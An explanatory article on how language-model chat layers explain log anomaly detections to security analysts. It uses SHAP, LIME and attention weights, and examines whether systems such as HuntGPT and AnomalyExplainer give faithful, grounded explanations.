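# How Chatbots Explain Log Anomalies to Security Analysts, and When the Explanations Are Unfaithful

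## Log anomalies, detectors, chatbots and what makes an explanation faithful

Log anomaly detection is the automatic search of computer records for unusual activity. Organisations use it to find failing software, intruders and employees who misuse their access. The program that searches the records, called the detector, usually returns a score or a label without a reason. Some security tools therefore add a language model, called the chat layer, which tells an analyst in ordinary prose why the detector flagged a record and then answers questions. Its explanation can be fluent and accurate about the log but still give a reason that had little to do with the detector's output. The analysts who read these explanations work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alerts.

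### From log record to alert

A log is a sequence of entries that software writes as it runs. An entry typically holds a timestamp, a level such as INFO or DEBUG, and a message, according to *Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023). *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers, describes logs as semi-structured because they mix free text with identifiers and code-like tokens. A log contains only the events that a developer chose to record, and not why a person did something.

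For many detectors, a parser first replaces the variable parts of each log message with placeholders, so that "Deleting block blk-1178 file /hadoop/dfs" becomes "Deleting block <\*> file <\*>". The pipeline then gives each template a number, the EventId, and groups events that share an identifier, such as a request ID, into a session (Jabri, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *LogSemFuse*). The detector receives a list of event numbers that no longer includes the name of the deleted file. Detectors that work on counts also discard the order of events. *Feature Selection for Fault Detection and Prediction based on Event Log Analysis* (2022) describes a vector whose entries give only how often each event occurred. Three failed logins followed by a successful one produce the same vector as a successful login followed by three failures, although a security analyst would read the two quite differently.

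From past logs the detector learns which sequences and combinations recur, and it scores a new session by how far it departs from them. The score can be quite a simple quantity. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, studies detectors that are themselves language models. Each working day of an employee becomes a text, and the anomaly score of that text $x$ is the average surprise of the model at its tokens (words or pieces of words):

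$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of positions that count towards the score. A day that the model predicts badly gets a high score. Scores above a threshold trigger alerts, and an analyst who sees only the alert cannot tell whether a session barely crossed the threshold or was far above it.

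Angdembay gives three reasons why the score may be high: the day was unusual for that worker, the worker differs from the people in the training data, or the record contains fields that are hard to predict. An analyst cannot tell from the score alone which reason applies. In his simulated workplace logs, part of the score reflected who the worker was, because the texts included profile lines (calendar, department, personality fields) as well as lines about behaviour. When he scored the behaviour lines alone, the probability that an insider's day of misuse scored higher than one of the same person's ordinary days rose from 0.684 to 0.851, where 0.5 is chance.

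### Why a person has to judge the alert

Because attacks are rare, most alerts are false unless the detector is almost perfect. If a million sessions a day include 100 attacks, a detector that catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary sessions raises 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, credit this argument to Axelsson and consider the effect a primary driver of alert fatigue, in which analysts start to skim by severity or suppress whole classes of alert. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) concludes from the same argument that the noise is structural and not caused by badly written rules.

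Alerts do not divide neatly into true and false. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the SOC of an American supercomputing centre, covering 2018 to 2022. The SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them belonged to attacks that succeeded. Many of the others were not mistakes. At least 27% concerned attacks that failed, and 49% were "benign triggers", where the tool had matched a real security event that had a legitimate business reason. These figures describe one SOC with an unusually open research network and a rule-based tool, and Yang and colleagues do not expect them to hold everywhere. Alert volumes also differ between organisations, and *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median at roughly 100 a day.

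The log often doesn't contain the fact that makes an event benign. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), a field study at a European SOC, included a case in which an internal machine probed the network and set off 15 alerts over four hours. The asset database listed that machine as the company's own vulnerability scanner, which made the case trivial, though the alerts would otherwise have deserved attention.

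Junior (Tier 1) analysts do this sorting, known as triage, and pass the serious cases upwards (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Atani, 2025, *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*). The 12 professionals whom Moosmann and colleagues tested on six cases decided correctly 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual root cause, and neither experience nor self-confidence predicted who would explain well. The sample is small and comes from a single SOC, but the results show why a tool that supplies reasons is attractive and why a competent analyst might miss a wrong one.

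### Dividing the score among the features

An attribution step is meant to recover some of the information that the score leaves out. An attribution is a number that measures how much one input feature raised or lowered the detector's output. The step is optional. Some tools give the chat layer only the record and the verdict, and others pass on internal signals from the detector, such as attention weights.

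The most common attributions are SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players and the detector's score is the payoff. Let $F$ be the set of all features, and let $v(S)$ be the score one would expect if one knew only the features in a subset $S$. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is

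$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the expected score when feature $i$ joins the features already known. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. A SHAP value is therefore a feature's contribution averaged over every order in which the features could become known. The values also have an additivity property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

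$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in F} \phi_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the detector's score for the record, and $\phi_0$, the base value, is the score one would expect without knowing any feature.

Consider an invented session. An account logs in at night after four failed attempts, from a device new to the detector, and uploads 40 gigabytes to an outside server. The threshold is 0.50 and the session scores 0.80. The base value is 0.10, and the SHAP values are +0.02 for the failed logins, +0.05 for the new device and +0.63 for the large upload:

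$$0.10 + 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.63 = 0.80$$

To see where the 0.63 comes from, suppose that the failed logins add 0.02 whatever else is known. Alone, the upload would add 0.59 and the new device 0.01, but together they add 0.68, because in the detector's training data a large upload from an unfamiliar device was rarer than either fact would suggest. The upload adds 0.59 if it comes first in the ordering and 0.67 if it comes after the device, so its average is 0.63. The device's average, calculated the same way, is 0.05. The extra 0.08 from the combination is split evenly between these two averages, so a reader can't tell from the list of SHAP values that the combination mattered.

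A second complication is that SHAP values depend on how the function $v$ is defined. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution satisfies three conditions: the values add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or makes it larger. But as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the proof takes $v$ as given, and there is more than one reasonable way to define the expected score when some features are unknown. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, which log features seldom are. Two careful calculations can thus give different SHAP values for the same detector and record. Further approximation is needed because the formula runs over every subset of the features, and 40 features have more than a trillion subsets. Detectors that consist of decision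 trees are an exception, since fast, exact methods exist for them.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the main alternative, which fits a simple, readable model to the detector's behaviour near a single record.

### From numbers to conversation

The language model receives only the prompt that the tool assembles, with no direct access to the detector, so anything the tool leaves out is unavailable to it. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) documents one such pipeline in full. The pipeline explains predictions of household electricity use, but the steps are the same as in security. A model that combines many decision trees predicts a week's consumption from nine features, and a SHAP calculation divides the prediction among them. The prompt then gives GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 some background on the domain, the predictor's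 accuracy figures, the prediction, the raw feature values, and the SHAP values in order of size. The language model turns this into a narrative, meaning prose written from a set of attributions. The instructions limit the narrative to six bullet points and 200 words, so the language model has to merge or drop some of the nine features.

For the invented session, a comparable prompt would include three features, their SHAP values, the base value and the score. It would leave out the rest of the night's log, the detector's training data and the company's list of approved servers, unless a designer added them.

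Writing the narrative loses more detail, since "+0.02", "+0.05" and even "+0.63" may all become "also contributed". It is also the first step that adds material. A language model draws on general knowledge from its training, for instance that repeated failed logins often precede a break-in. This knowledge makes a bare number readable, but it can also introduce a reason that the detector never used. Jabri and colleagues warn that prompting a language model directly does not ensure that its explanation rests on the evidence behind the anomaly decision. Ma and colleagues similarly note that log summaries and diagnoses can appear coherent when the logs support them only weakly.

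Follow-up questions can require information that the prompt doesn't contain. Suppose the analyst asks what the session would have scored without the upload. A chat layer that has only the SHAP values can subtract 0.63 from 0.80 and answer 0.17. The invented detector would return 0.13, because the new device adds only 0.01 when there is no upload to combine with. Both scores are below the threshold, so the error does no harm here, but with scores closer to 0.50 it could change whether the session appears anomalous. Unless the tool lets the chat layer run the detector again, every reply to a "what if" question is an inference from the prompt, and the wording may not reveal this to the analyst.

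### Faithful, grounded, correct and plausible

The most important distinction for such a tool, between plausibility and faithfulness, comes from research on language processing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), building on earlier work, separates these two properties, which people often confuse. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is how accurately the interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. An interpretation can have either without the other. In an example close to a chat layer, a separate component trained on explanations written by people writes a textual explanation of a model's decision. It will be good at sounding right, but nothing guarantees that its explanation describes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case,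 and illustrate it with a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

An explanation of a log detector's score is faithful if it gives the factors that actually produced the score. Security analysts also need the explanation to be grounded and correct, because they check it against the log and use it to understand the event. It is grounded if every value or event it states appears in the data supplied to the chat layer. It is correct if it interprets the log record accurately, regardless of what the detector relied on.

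A hallucination is a stated value, event or fact that is false or absent from the supplied data. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source text, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source cannot confirm. Reporting the 40-gigabyte upload as 400 gigabytes would be intrinsic, and inventing a second upload would be extrinsic. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) also uses the term "faithfulness hallucination" for text that departs from the user's instructions or the supplied context. The term is confusing because this is much closer to a failure of grounding than to unfaithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. An explanation can respect its prompt perfectly and still misdescribe the detector. Hallucinations are hard to spot because they sound confident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025)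 calls them "overconfident, plausible falsehoods" and describes a model that gave three different wrong dates for one man's birthday, despite being asked to answer only if it knew.

Suppose the invented session from earlier has an ordinary cause. An employee had just received a new company laptop, mistyped the password four times, and left the machine to make its first full backup overnight. Below are four explanations a chat layer might give, with an assessment of each.

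| Explanation (invented) | Faithful | Grounded | Correct | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The detector flagged this session for its four failed logins, a common sign of password guessing." | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The detector flagged this session because the account contacted a known botnet address." | No | No | No | Yes |
| "A 40-gigabyte upload produced most of the score." | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as it goes | Yes |
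| "A 40-gigabyte upload produced most of the score. Someone is stealing company data." | Yes | Yes, for the upload | No | Yes |

The explanation about failed logins is the hardest to recognize as unfaithful, because the four failures are in the record and any analyst knows that attackers guess passwords. But the failures contributed only 0.02 of the 0.80 score, and without them the session would have scored 0.78 and raised the same alert. An analyst who trusts the explanation calls the employee, hears about the mistyped password, and closes the case without looking at the upload. That does no harm here, but if the upload were a theft, she would miss it even though the detector had picked out the right event.

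The botnet address (a botnet is a network of hijacked computers) is a cruder error, which anyone who searches the log can find. The upload explanation directs the analyst to the feature that drove the score and leaves the interpretation to her. The version that adds a theft is just as faithful about the score but wrong about what happened that night. The upload is in the data, but the theft is an interpretation that no attribution could have established, because SHAP values describe how the detector computed its score, not the employee's purpose. Angdembay similarly says that an explanation of prediction error is not a finding about a person's intent.

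All four explanations are plausible, so asking readers whether an explanation convinces them would not separate the good from the bad. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also distrust task performance as a measure of faithfulness. In their thought experiment, an explanation system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misstates what the model relied on.

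An explanation's grounding can be checked against the log and its correctness by investigating the event, but a test of faithfulness has to involve the detector, for instance by removing the feature the explanation names and scoring the record again. Researchers have often been careless about the difference between faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg cite the original SHAP paper as an example of work that blurs the two, and Lundberg and Lee did count agreement with human intuition in their method's favour. Six years later the log-analysis literature still seemed to have the problem, since Ma and colleagues called for evaluating faithfulness "instead of plausibility alone".

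However, nearly every explanation would fail a strict yes-or-no standard, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between tasks and even between individual inputs. With a chat layer, faithfulness can be lost at two steps, since the SHAP values approximate the detector and the narrative approximates the SHAP values. Even a narrative that repeats every attribution to the second decimal still contains any errors from the attribution step. In the invented session, it would not mention the 0.08 that came from a large upload and a new device occurring together.

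## HuntGPT: a chatbot given the detector's feature attributions

HuntGPT, a prototype dashboard built at the University of Oulu in Finland, flags suspicious network connections and explains them in conversation (Ali and Kostakos, 2023). Its chat layer receives a written account of the features that influenced the detector, so its explanations have a better chance of being faithful than those of a chat layer given only the verdict. Ali and Kostakos measured the language model's knowledge of security and the readability of its prose, but did not test whether its explanations were faithful. Evaluations of later log chatbots have relied on similarly indirect measures.

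### From a connection to an explanation

The detector is a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Ali and Kostakos trained it on KDD99, a public collection of network connections from a 1999 competition. Each connection has 41 features, such as its duration and the number of bytes it carried, and a label that marks it as normal or a type of attack. Because the random forest learned from labelled attacks, it can also identify the type of attack, unlike a detector trained only on normal activity.

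Ali, Kostakos and Sheikhi (2026), in the journal version of *HuntGPT*, report an accuracy of 99.73% on a 10% sample of KDD99. This figure is a poor measure of how well the detector finds rare attacks. Of the 494,021 connections in the training data, 391,458 were denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a machine with traffic. Only 1,178 belonged to the two categories in which an intruder gets in from outside or gains administrator rights. On data with these proportions, a detector that misclassified all 1,178 and got everything else right would still be 99.76% accurate. The authors accept that KDD99 does not represent modern traffic and say they used it to demonstrate the architecture.

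The tool handles each connection in five steps:

1. The random forest classifies the connection.
2. SHAP and LIME estimate which features influenced the result, and a component called the explainer turns their output into two plots and a short text.
3. A database stores the text in a field called "Factors", next to the prediction and a number that links to the original record.
4. When an analyst opens the alert, the dashboard sends this information to GPT-3.5 Turbo along with prepared instructions.
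5. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes an analysis and answers the analyst's questions.

GPT-3.5 Turbo accepts only text, so it is given the Factors field, while the analyst sees the plots. The dashboard also shows the original record. According to the journal version, the chat layer receives feature values only as numbers, which prevents an attacker from hiding instructions for the chatbot in the traffic's content.

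### What the attributions make possible

A chat layer without attributions has to guess which features mattered. In *Can LLMs Explain AI?* (2026), Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues measured how well two newer language models guess. They trained random forests on three intrusion datasets, then gave GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B a description of the features, 50 rows of data and 50 predictions. On average, 67% of GPT-5's top three features were also among the top features according to SHAP or LIME, compared with 33% for GPT-OSS-20B. On the dataset with 41 features, the same number as KDD99, GPT-5 scored 33% and GPT-OSS-20B scored zero.

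On another dataset, both models overrated the user agent, the text a browser or other program uses to identify itself to a website. Its SHAP importance was close to zero, but an odd user agent is a familiar warning sign in security work, so an analyst could easily have believed the explanation. Freitas and colleagues found the explanations substantially more faithful when they added the SHAP and LIME results to the prompt, but they report no agreement scores for that condition.

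HuntGPT's chat layer doesn't need this guesswork, but nothing in the design limits GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanations to the Factors field. Suppose the tool flags a connection as a denial-of-service attack, mainly because the same machine received hundreds of connections in the previous two seconds. The record also shows that most of those connections were never completed, but this feature barely affected the detector's decision. Incomplete connections are the textbook sign of a SYN flood, a common denial-of-service attack, so GPT-3.5 Turbo might give them as the reason for the alert.

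That explanation would be grounded, and it could be correct about the attack, but it would be unfaithful. This might not matter to an analyst who only has to decide whether to block the traffic. But Ali and Kostakos also intend the dashboard to help developers understand the model's shortcomings, and a developer who believed this explanation might expect the detector to catch a slower SYN flood with fewer connections, which it could well miss.

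Some detail may be lost before anything reaches the chat layer. The published database schema describes the Factors field as "textual descriptions" and does not specify whether they include the size or direction of each attribution. According to the schema, the LIME plot explains the individual record, but the SHAP plot shows the top features for the predicted class of attack. A feature that matters for most denial-of-service attacks may have mattered little for the record under review. If the Factors field mixes the two kinds of attribution, GPT-3.5 Turbo could repeat it word for word and still mislead the analyst.

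Ali, Kostakos and Sheikhi acknowledge that the text is a "lossy projection" of the SHAP and LIME outputs. Their main safeguard is to show the plots beside it, so an analyst can notice when the two disagree. This is an advantage over a tool that shows only prose, but only if the analyst can read the plots. In a survey by Freitas and colleagues, only 14 of 38 participants found SHAP and LIME plots easy to understand, and three preferred them to explanations a language model had written from the same attributions. Only six participants had advanced knowledge of security, so working analysts may understand the plots better.

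### Exam scores and readability

Ali and Kostakos tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo knew enough about security to help an analyst by giving it practice questions from professional exams. It correctly answered 82.5% of 40 questions from a study guide for the Certified Information Security Manager exam, 80% of 10 from an official quiz for the same exam, and 72% of 25 from a quiz on security fundamentals.

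These exams don't involve the detector, so GPT-3.5 Turbo would have scored the same if every Factors field had been blank. A model that scores higher could also produce more convincing unfaithful explanations, because it can draw on more textbook security reasons in place of the detector's own.

Ali and Kostakos then applied six readability formulas to 20 explanations and 20 chat logs, each with about six questions. One of the formulas, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

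$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The explanations scored 15.7 and the chat logs 14.9, both of which correspond to the later years of college. Most of the other formulas rated both at graduate level, although the authors wanted to reach users with minimal security experience.

Five of the six formulas count only letters, syllables, words and sentences. If an explanation used "decreased" where "increased" was correct for a feature's effect on the score, all five results would stay the same, because the two words have equal numbers of letters and syllables. Naming the wrong feature would change the results only if its name were longer or shorter than the correct one.

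The authors could have tested faithfulness by comparing each of the 20 explanations with its Factors field, which was in the tool's database. In the journal version they propose a similar measure, the share of explanations that preserve the top SHAP features and the direction of their influence, but leave it to future work. Other researchers have since measured such errors in other systems. The authors also plan a study in which analysts would judge whether each explanation matches the attributions and, separately, whether it matches what happened on the network. They state that neither the exams nor the readability formulas validate the explanations. The journal version appeared in June 2026, almost three years after the preprint, and still used GPT-3.5 Turbo, although much stronger models had long been available.

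In their 2026 survey, Ndichu and colleagues credit HuntGPT with a different dataset (CICIDS2017), an analyst study and a 37% reduction in investigation time. None of the three appears in the 2023 paper they cite or in the journal version.

### A conversation that leaves the alert behind

Ali and Kostakos print a sample conversation that begins with a denial-of-service alert. The user asks how to prevent such an attack, and GPT-3.5 Turbo recommends traffic monitoring, firewalls, load balancers and limits on request rates. The user then asks what a firewall is, whether any are free, how to install one called ZoneAlarm, and how to configure it for a small home network. The last answer includes advice to turn on "Stealth Mode" and keep the program updated.

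Only the first of the five answers relates to the alert, and it uses only the attack type. None of them mentions a feature of the flagged connection or an attribution. The same conversation could have followed any denial-of-service alert, including a false one. It also moves away from the original problem, since a personal firewall on a home computer will not stop a flood of traffic aimed at an organisation's servers.

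Ali, Kostakos and Sheikhi view the conversation more favourably. They concede that the initial explanation of an alert is too technical for a non-expert, but argue that follow-up questions make the tool accessible because the user can ask for whatever is missing. They have not yet tested this with real beginners, though the sample does show a beginner getting basic questions answered. But the chat window looks the same whether an answer comes from the Factors field or from general knowledge. A user who has just read an explanation of the alert could easily assume that the advice also reflects what the detector found.

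Answers about firewalls can be judged for correctness but not for faithfulness. Faithfulness would matter for questions such as "Which feature mattered most?" or "Would fewer connections still have raised the alert?", but the sample contains no such questions.

### Log chatbots scored by word overlap

Users upload a log file to CYGENT, another chatbot from Oulu. In *CYGENT*, Balasubramanian, Seby and Kostakos (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo for the conversation and Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, to summarise the log. They fine-tuned Davinci on about 80 example summaries, which they produced with hand-written rules and some manual editing. To choose between Davinci and six other models, they compared each model's summaries of five logs with reference summaries.

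One of their measures was ROUGE-1, which counts the words that two texts share. Its F-score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the output} + \text{words in the reference}}$$

In an invented example, the reference is "The large upload raised the score and the failed logins did not." The output "The failed logins raised the score and the large upload did not" reverses the meaning but gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score of 1.0 because it contains the same words. It still scores 0.82 on ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, and this is higher than any ROUGE-2 score in the CYGENT results. A fair paraphrase, "Most of the anomaly came from data leaving the network", scores only 0.18 on ROUGE-1.

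Balasubramanian and colleagues also used BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words in context and so gives more credit for synonyms. Davinci scored between 0.91 and 0.97. High BERTScores are weaker evidence than they seem, because one summary by the smallest GPT-3 model scored 0.81 even though it shared so few words with its reference that its ROUGE-1 score was 0.09.

These measures can reveal a summary that omits most of the reference or discusses something else. They are poor at catching one wrong digit in an IP address, because it changes only one word in a long text. They can't measure faithfulness here, because the summaries describe a log, not a detector's score.

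In *LLMLogAnalyzer*, Cai, Ryan and Karie (2025) evaluated a chatbot of the same name, based on Llama 3, using ROUGE-1 and a similar measure called cosine similarity. They wrote reference answers to 16 questions covering seven tasks, then asked several chatbots the questions about each of four logs. On the anomaly detection questions, the larger version of LLMLogAnalyzer averaged 0.42 on ROUGE-1 across the four logs, against 0.26 for ChatGPT with GPT-4o. The paper's table of averages repeats the results for one log, from an Apache web server. LLMLogAnalyzer may have scored higher because it found more of the anomalies, or only because its answers were closer to the reference answers in length and vocabulary.

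LLMLogAnalyzer's design addresses the problem in HuntGPT's sample conversation. Before each answer, a component called the router classifies the question by whether it needs all the log events, a search for particular entries, or no log data. A question about installing ZoneAlarm should fall into the last group. If the chatbot displayed the router's classification, the analyst would know when an answer came from general knowledge. The router is a language model, though, and could misclassify a question about the log.

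### Checking the wording against the attributions

Members of the Oulu group have since tried to check explanations against attributions directly. In *ExAI5G*, Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2026) had four open-weight language models explain the verdicts of an intrusion detector for 5G networks. Each prompt listed five features with their values and attributions, along with a rule that approximated the detector's behaviour. A program then tested whether words such as "high" and "low" in the explanation agreed with the sign of each attribution. *ExAI5G* reports that modern language models can score perfectly on this test. A larger language model also rated how useful each explanation was, but it was given only the explanation's text, so it could not have identified a reason that the detector never used.

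The program compares explanations with attributions, which HuntGPT's evaluation did not do, but the test wrongly equates a feature's influence with its value. The language model is prompted to describe a value as "high", "large" or "a key indicator" if its attribution is positive, and as "low", "small" or "not a concern" if it is negative. But a low value can also make an alert more likely. Sheikhi and colleagues calculate each attribution by multiplying the value's difference from the average by the average slope of the detector's output as the value changes. When a low value makes an alert more likely, both numbers are negative, so the attribution is positive.

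The prompt's sample answer contains such a case. It describes a gap of 0.001 seconds between packets as "unusually low" and a strong sign of automated activity. That is sensible security reasoning, but if the attribution was positive, as the sample implies, the word "low" contradicts its sign. Calling the gap "high" would match the sign but misstate the record.

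## AnomalyExplainer: a chatbot given the detector's attention weights

AnomalyExplainer is a chatbot that finds anomalies in an uploaded log file and reports which words received the most weight inside the detector. Balasubramanian, Kankanamge and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AnomalyExplainerBot*. They built it at the University of Oulu, where Ali and Kostakos had built HuntGPT. It uses attention weights, which a language model calculates as it processes text, instead of HuntGPT's SHAP and LIME attributions. Experiments since 2019 have found that attention weights are often a poor guide to which words produced a prediction, although they can look like a direct record of how the detector reached its verdict because they come from inside it. Balasubramanian and colleagues did not test whether AnomalyExplainer's explanations were faithful.

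### The detector and its results

The detector is RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters. Balasubramanian and colleagues fine-tuned it on 4,000 records to label logs as normal or anomalous. The records came from HDFS, a public set of logs from the Hadoop Distributed File System, which stores files as blocks spread over many machines. According to *SoK* (2022), a study of explanation methods in security, the dataset has 11.2 million entries, only 29 types of event and an anomaly rate of 2.9%.

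The authors compared RoBERTa with three other language models on 500 test records. They published rates, from which the number of anomalies found can be worked out:

| Detector | Accuracy | Anomalies found |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 95.4% | 0 of 23 |
| DeBERTa | 98.4% | 15 of 23 |
| RoBERTa | 99.6% | 21 of 23 |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 23 of 23 |

Falcon-7B labelled all 500 records normal and was right 95.4% of the time, so 23 of them must have been anomalies. RoBERTa found 21 of the anomalies (91%), missed two and raised no false alarms, for an accuracy of 99.6%. Because the test had so few anomalies, the 91% is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 98%.

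AnomalyExplainer uses RoBERTa because Mistral-7B was too large to integrate efficiently. When the detector flags nothing, the chatbot replies that it found no anomaly, so if the detector missed one, the user would get no explanation that might help them notice it.

### Two texts about the same record

When RoBERTa flags a record, the user sees two texts side by side. One describes the event, rates its severity, and lists possible causes and recommended actions. The other is an explainability report based on the attention weights. GPT-4o writes the chatbot's replies. A separate tab shows attention diagrams from BERTViz and attributions from Captum.

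Only the attention report uses information from inside the detector. The detector outputs just "normal" or "anomalous", so GPT-4o has to infer the severity, causes and actions from the record and its general knowledge. If a record shows that a machine failed to send a block to another machine, GPT-4o might suggest a failing disk and recommend checking the machine. As with HuntGPT, the suggested cause could be correct without being the reason for the alert.

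### What an attention weight measures

RoBERTa represents each token of a record as a list of numbers, which it revises in 12 successive layers. Each layer has 12 components called attention heads, which update each token's representation with information from the other tokens. For token $i$, a head gives every token $j$ a weight:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})} \qquad\qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

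The head calculates the query $q_i$, the key $k_j$ and the value $v_j$ from the tokens' current representations, and $d$ is the length of the query and key. A closer match between query and key gives a larger weight. The weights for each token $i$ add up to 1, and the head's output $o_i$ is the weighted sum of the values. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes an attention weight as how much a particular word counts when the model computes the next representation of the current word. A record of 50 tokens produces 2,500 weights in each of 144 heads, or 360,000 in total.

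The second formula shows why a large weight need not mean a large influence: what a token contributes also depends on its value $v_j$ and on what later parts of the model do with it. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a simplified classifier with a single layer, where this is easy to calculate. If the classifier has one head, each token contributes its attention weight multiplied by an effect that depends on its value. In this invented example, a positive total means "anomalous":

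| Token | Attention weight | Effect per unit of attention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| block | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| exception | 0.30 | +2 | +0.60 |
| served | 0.10 | −3 | −0.30 |

The total is +0.30, so the classifier flags the record, and it does so because of "exception". A list of attention weights would put "block" first, although "block" contributed nothing to the total. Because attention weights are never negative, the list would also make "served" look like weak evidence for an anomaly, when it was evidence against one. Lopardo and colleagues give an example from a real sentiment classifier, in which averaged attention ranked "popular" as the most important word but LIME and the gradient-based methods did not.

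### How the report summarises the weights

The report's algorithm first gives each token a score, which is the average attention it received from all $n$ tokens in the record, across all $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}$$

The report lists the highest-scoring tokens as "top attended tokens". The algorithm takes the attention weights, the tokens and a few settings as input. It does not use RoBERTa's classification, so a normal record would get the same kind of list. It also does not use Captum's attributions, although the paper describes the report as drawing on both tools.

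The average also includes many weights that could not have affected the verdict. A RoBERTa classifier normally calculates its verdict from the final representation of a marker at the start of the text, so in the last layer, only the weights used to update that marker matter. For a 50-token record, the algorithm counts them equally with the weights used to update each of the other 49 tokens, whose final representations the classifier does not use.

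Next, the algorithm looks for "focused" heads by calculating the entropy of each head's weights:

$$E_i = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\log\alpha_{ij}$$

Entropy is zero if all the weight falls on one token, and 3.9 if the weight is spread evenly over 50 tokens. The algorithm averages $E_i$ over the tokens and reports the heads with the lowest averages.

However, a head with low entropy may have little effect on the model's output. Clark and colleagues, whose paper AnomalyExplainer cites for its method, studied BERT, the model from which RoBERTa was developed. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to a marker that separates passages of text. From layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to this marker barely altered BERT's output. Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to the marker when its usual function, such as linking a verb to its object, doesn't apply. Such a head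 would have very low entropy, so the report would present it as one of the most focused.

The layer ranking magnifies the problem because the algorithm scores each layer by averaging the reciprocals of its heads' entropies. A layer with 11 heads at an entropy of 2 and one idle head at 0.01 scores 8.8, while a layer whose 12 heads all have an entropy of 0.5 scores only 2.

The algorithm prints a "bias detected" warning when attention to such markers exceeds a threshold, but it leaves the markers in the token ranking and the idle heads in the list of focused heads. An analyst might also think "bias" means a fault in the detector, although Clark and colleagues found the pattern in ordinary text.

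It is unclear how often this happens with logs. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) found that the markers received very little attention when BERT processed program code, which resembles logs in some ways. The review *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) notes that the markers can still attract a lot of attention after fine-tuning, depending on the task.

The interface's report also covers "dependencies" and "contextual patterns", neither of which is among the algorithm's outputs. The algorithm averages over the tokens $i$, so its outputs don't show which token gave weight to which. If GPT-4o had only these outputs, it would have had to infer any dependency between two words from the words themselves.

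### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argue that if attention explains predictions faithfully, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention weights should change the prediction. They tested both properties on recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and were common before transformers such as BERT.

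To test the first property, Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's representation. They also deleted each word in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed. On film reviews, the word ranking from attention had an agreement of 0.37 with the ranking from gradients and about 0.30 with the ranking from deletion, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A much simpler network that did not mix information between words reached about 0.65 for gradients. They suspect that attention fails in the more complex network because each word's representation contains information from the words around it.

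To test the second property, they shuffled the attention weights or searched for very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, most of the attention was on "waste", but they found weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same prediction. A reader shown the second set would have reached quite a different conclusion about the network.

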